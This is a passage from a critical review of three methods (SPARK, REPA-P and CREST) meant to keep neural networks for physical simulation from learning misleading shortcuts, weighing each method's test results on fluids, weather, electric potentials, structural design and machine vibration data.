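SPARK, the method for generating examples, instead requires each system's physical parameters, such as its viscosity. The researchers first train a network to compress the system's states together with these parameters and then reconstruct the states. The network matches each compressed state to the nearest entry in a learned dictionary of typical states. The researchers then combine nearby entries to make new training examples, which they gradually add while training a second network to predict the motion.

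The fluid test used viscosities from 10⁻¹ down to 10⁻⁸ for training, and 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁰ for testing. The error of the best of the eight baselines, a network called NMO, rose by only 1 per cent at the new viscosities. Internal friction has little effect on a flow when viscosity is this low, so the change may hardly have altered the motion. Because the best baseline barely failed, the test can't show that a method repaired a shortcut.

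A weather test gives somewhat better evidence. The researchers trained the networks on variables such as surface pressure and air temperature, then tested them on two others. NMO's error rose by 30 per cent, from 0.0432 to 0.0563, and SPARK's by 5 per cent, from 0.0327 to 0.0344. However, the paper gives three different pairs of figures for SPARK on these data.

The comparison with NMO also doesn't isolate the effect of the extra examples, because SPARK uses its own prediction network. In a separate test on storm data, the researchers added SPARK to existing networks. It halved the error of one, PredRNN, when only a fifth of the data was available, but reduced it by only 4 per cent with all the data. The method therefore seems to help most when data is scarce.

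Combining existing examples may not separate a cue from the quantity it accompanies. If two carts both satisfy s = 3v, any average of them does too, so the new cart supports the same shortcut. SPARK combines compressed states, where the relation need not be linear, so it could produce examples that break it by chance, but the method does not require them. Averages of valid states can also violate nonlinear physical laws. The researchers compared the energy spectra of SPARK's predictions with real ones, which tests the final predictions but not the generated examples.

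### Making the middle layers decodable

Jia and colleagues worked with diffusion models that generate physical fields, such as an electric potential U for a given charge density ρ. In their units, a correct potential satisfies

−ΔU = ρ,

where Δ is the sum of the second derivatives in the two directions. The difference −ΔU − ρ, called the residual, measures how badly a field violates the equation. Their baseline penalised the residual of the network's output only.

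Their method, REPA-P, adds small readouts that convert the activations of selected middle layers into physical fields, and penalises the residuals of those fields too. The training loss is

denoising error + c₁ · (output residual)² + c₂ · (middle-layer residual)².

Both penalties become stricter as noise in the input falls. Gradients from the added term reach the middle layers without passing through the rest of the network. The researchers discard the readouts after training, so they add no time to generating a field. The method requires the equations and boundary conditions in differentiable form, but developers do not need to identify a misleading cue.

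The average residual for the electric potential fell from 0.381 to 0.128 with the readout at the narrowest layer, and to 0.188 with the extra penalty at the output layer instead. About three-quarters of the improvement therefore did not require a decodable middle layer. The test used the same kind of charges as the training data, so the result is evidence of better physical accuracy but not of greater robustness.

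The main test under changed conditions was structural design. The network receives the loads and supports and outputs a shape that should be as stiff as possible for a given amount of material. The error is the relative difference between the compliance (flexibility under the load) of that shape and that of a reference optimum. The baseline did better with new support arrangements than with familiar ones, so there was no sign that it had learned a shortcut tied to the supports.

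The repaired figures in the table come from the version with a readout at the narrowest layer. The paper's summary instead combines the best results of two networks. A version with readouts in the early layers had an error of 4.17 per cent on familiar supports but 9.07 per cent on new ones, which was worse than the baseline. Results also varied erratically with the strength of the penalty, and on familiar supports three of the six strengths produced larger errors than the baseline.

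Jia and colleagues argue that the method forces the network to reason with physical quantities. Their results show only that physical fields became decodable, which the training objective directly rewarded. An interchange intervention on the decoded potential would show whether later layers use it.

Satisfying the equations can also be too weak a requirement. In the turbulence task, the penalty applies only to nonzero velocity at the wall and to a lack of smoothness elsewhere in the field. A field of zeros incurs no penalty but contains no information about the turbulence.

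### Restoring brief events to a summary

Many networks turn a long recording into one number by computing features at every time step, averaging them and applying a linear readout. Wang shows that averaging can make the best available rule a shortcut. Suppose events occupy a fraction ε of T time steps. One sensor shows the target y during the events, and noise with standard deviation s₀ throughout. A second sensor shows γy outside the events, with noise s₁, but this relation holds only in the training conditions. If y has variance 1, the signal-to-noise ratios after averaging are

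events: ε²T/s₀²

background: (1 − ε)γ²T/s₁².

With T = 200, ε = 0.05, γ = 0.5 and both noise levels equal to 1, the ratios are 0.5 and 47.5. The best linear rule has a mean squared error of 0.02 in training but 1.00 when the background relation disappears, the same error as always predicting the average. Averaging the first sensor over only the ten event steps would give an error of 0.09 in both cases. The shortcut lowers the training error, as it did when the laboratory could measure a cart's size more accurately than its speed.

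Wang's method, CREST, looks for events by subtracting a smoothed version of each feature from the original. The steps with the largest differences count as events, and the method estimates how many to select from how sharply the differences are concentrated. The network's summary is then

α · (event average − average of the rest) + (1 − α) · overall average,

where α is larger when the events are briefer. Subtracting the rest removes background that is the same in both parts. The selection needs no labels for the events or the misleading cue, and no equations. It does require developers to know that brief, abrupt events determine the answer.

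In the gear test, simulated machines with damaged teeth ran slowly in the training data, so low speed indicated damage. In a second simulated test, the task was to estimate a wall's stiffness from impacts, and the misleading cue was the strength of the driving force. When this cue no longer predicted stiffness, the error was 1.377 with an ordinary attention-based summary and 0.683 with CREST. On recordings of real bearings, the error was 0.874 with the ordinary summary and 0.589 with CREST. The bearing test may partly measure extrapolation, because its motor load was higher than any in training.

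Wang also followed an attention-based network during training on the gear data. At first, its summary became more similar to the features at the event steps. This similarity then fell below the level expected by chance, while the error on familiar data kept falling. The summary had stopped reflecting the events, but the features at those steps could still contain the relevant information, so this doesn't show that training erased it.

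Wang also tested whether the networks used the events by replacing selected time steps with values interpolated from their neighbours. Replacing the true events hardly affected the attention-based network's predictions, while replacing the steps that CREST had selected greatly increased the error of the network that used CREST. CREST is the only one of the four repairs with direct evidence that the network uses the part of the data that contains the physical information. The test shows which time steps matter, but not whether the network computes the right quantity from them.

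Choosing the steady parts of a recording instead of the abrupt ones gave the worst results of all the settings tested, so CREST's benefit did not come only from averaging over fewer steps. CREST would probably fail if the misleading cue were also brief and coincided with the event, or if the answer depended on slow changes throughout the recording. Even in the gear test, where CREST's assumption holds, the error without the cue was still about four times as high as in familiar conditions.
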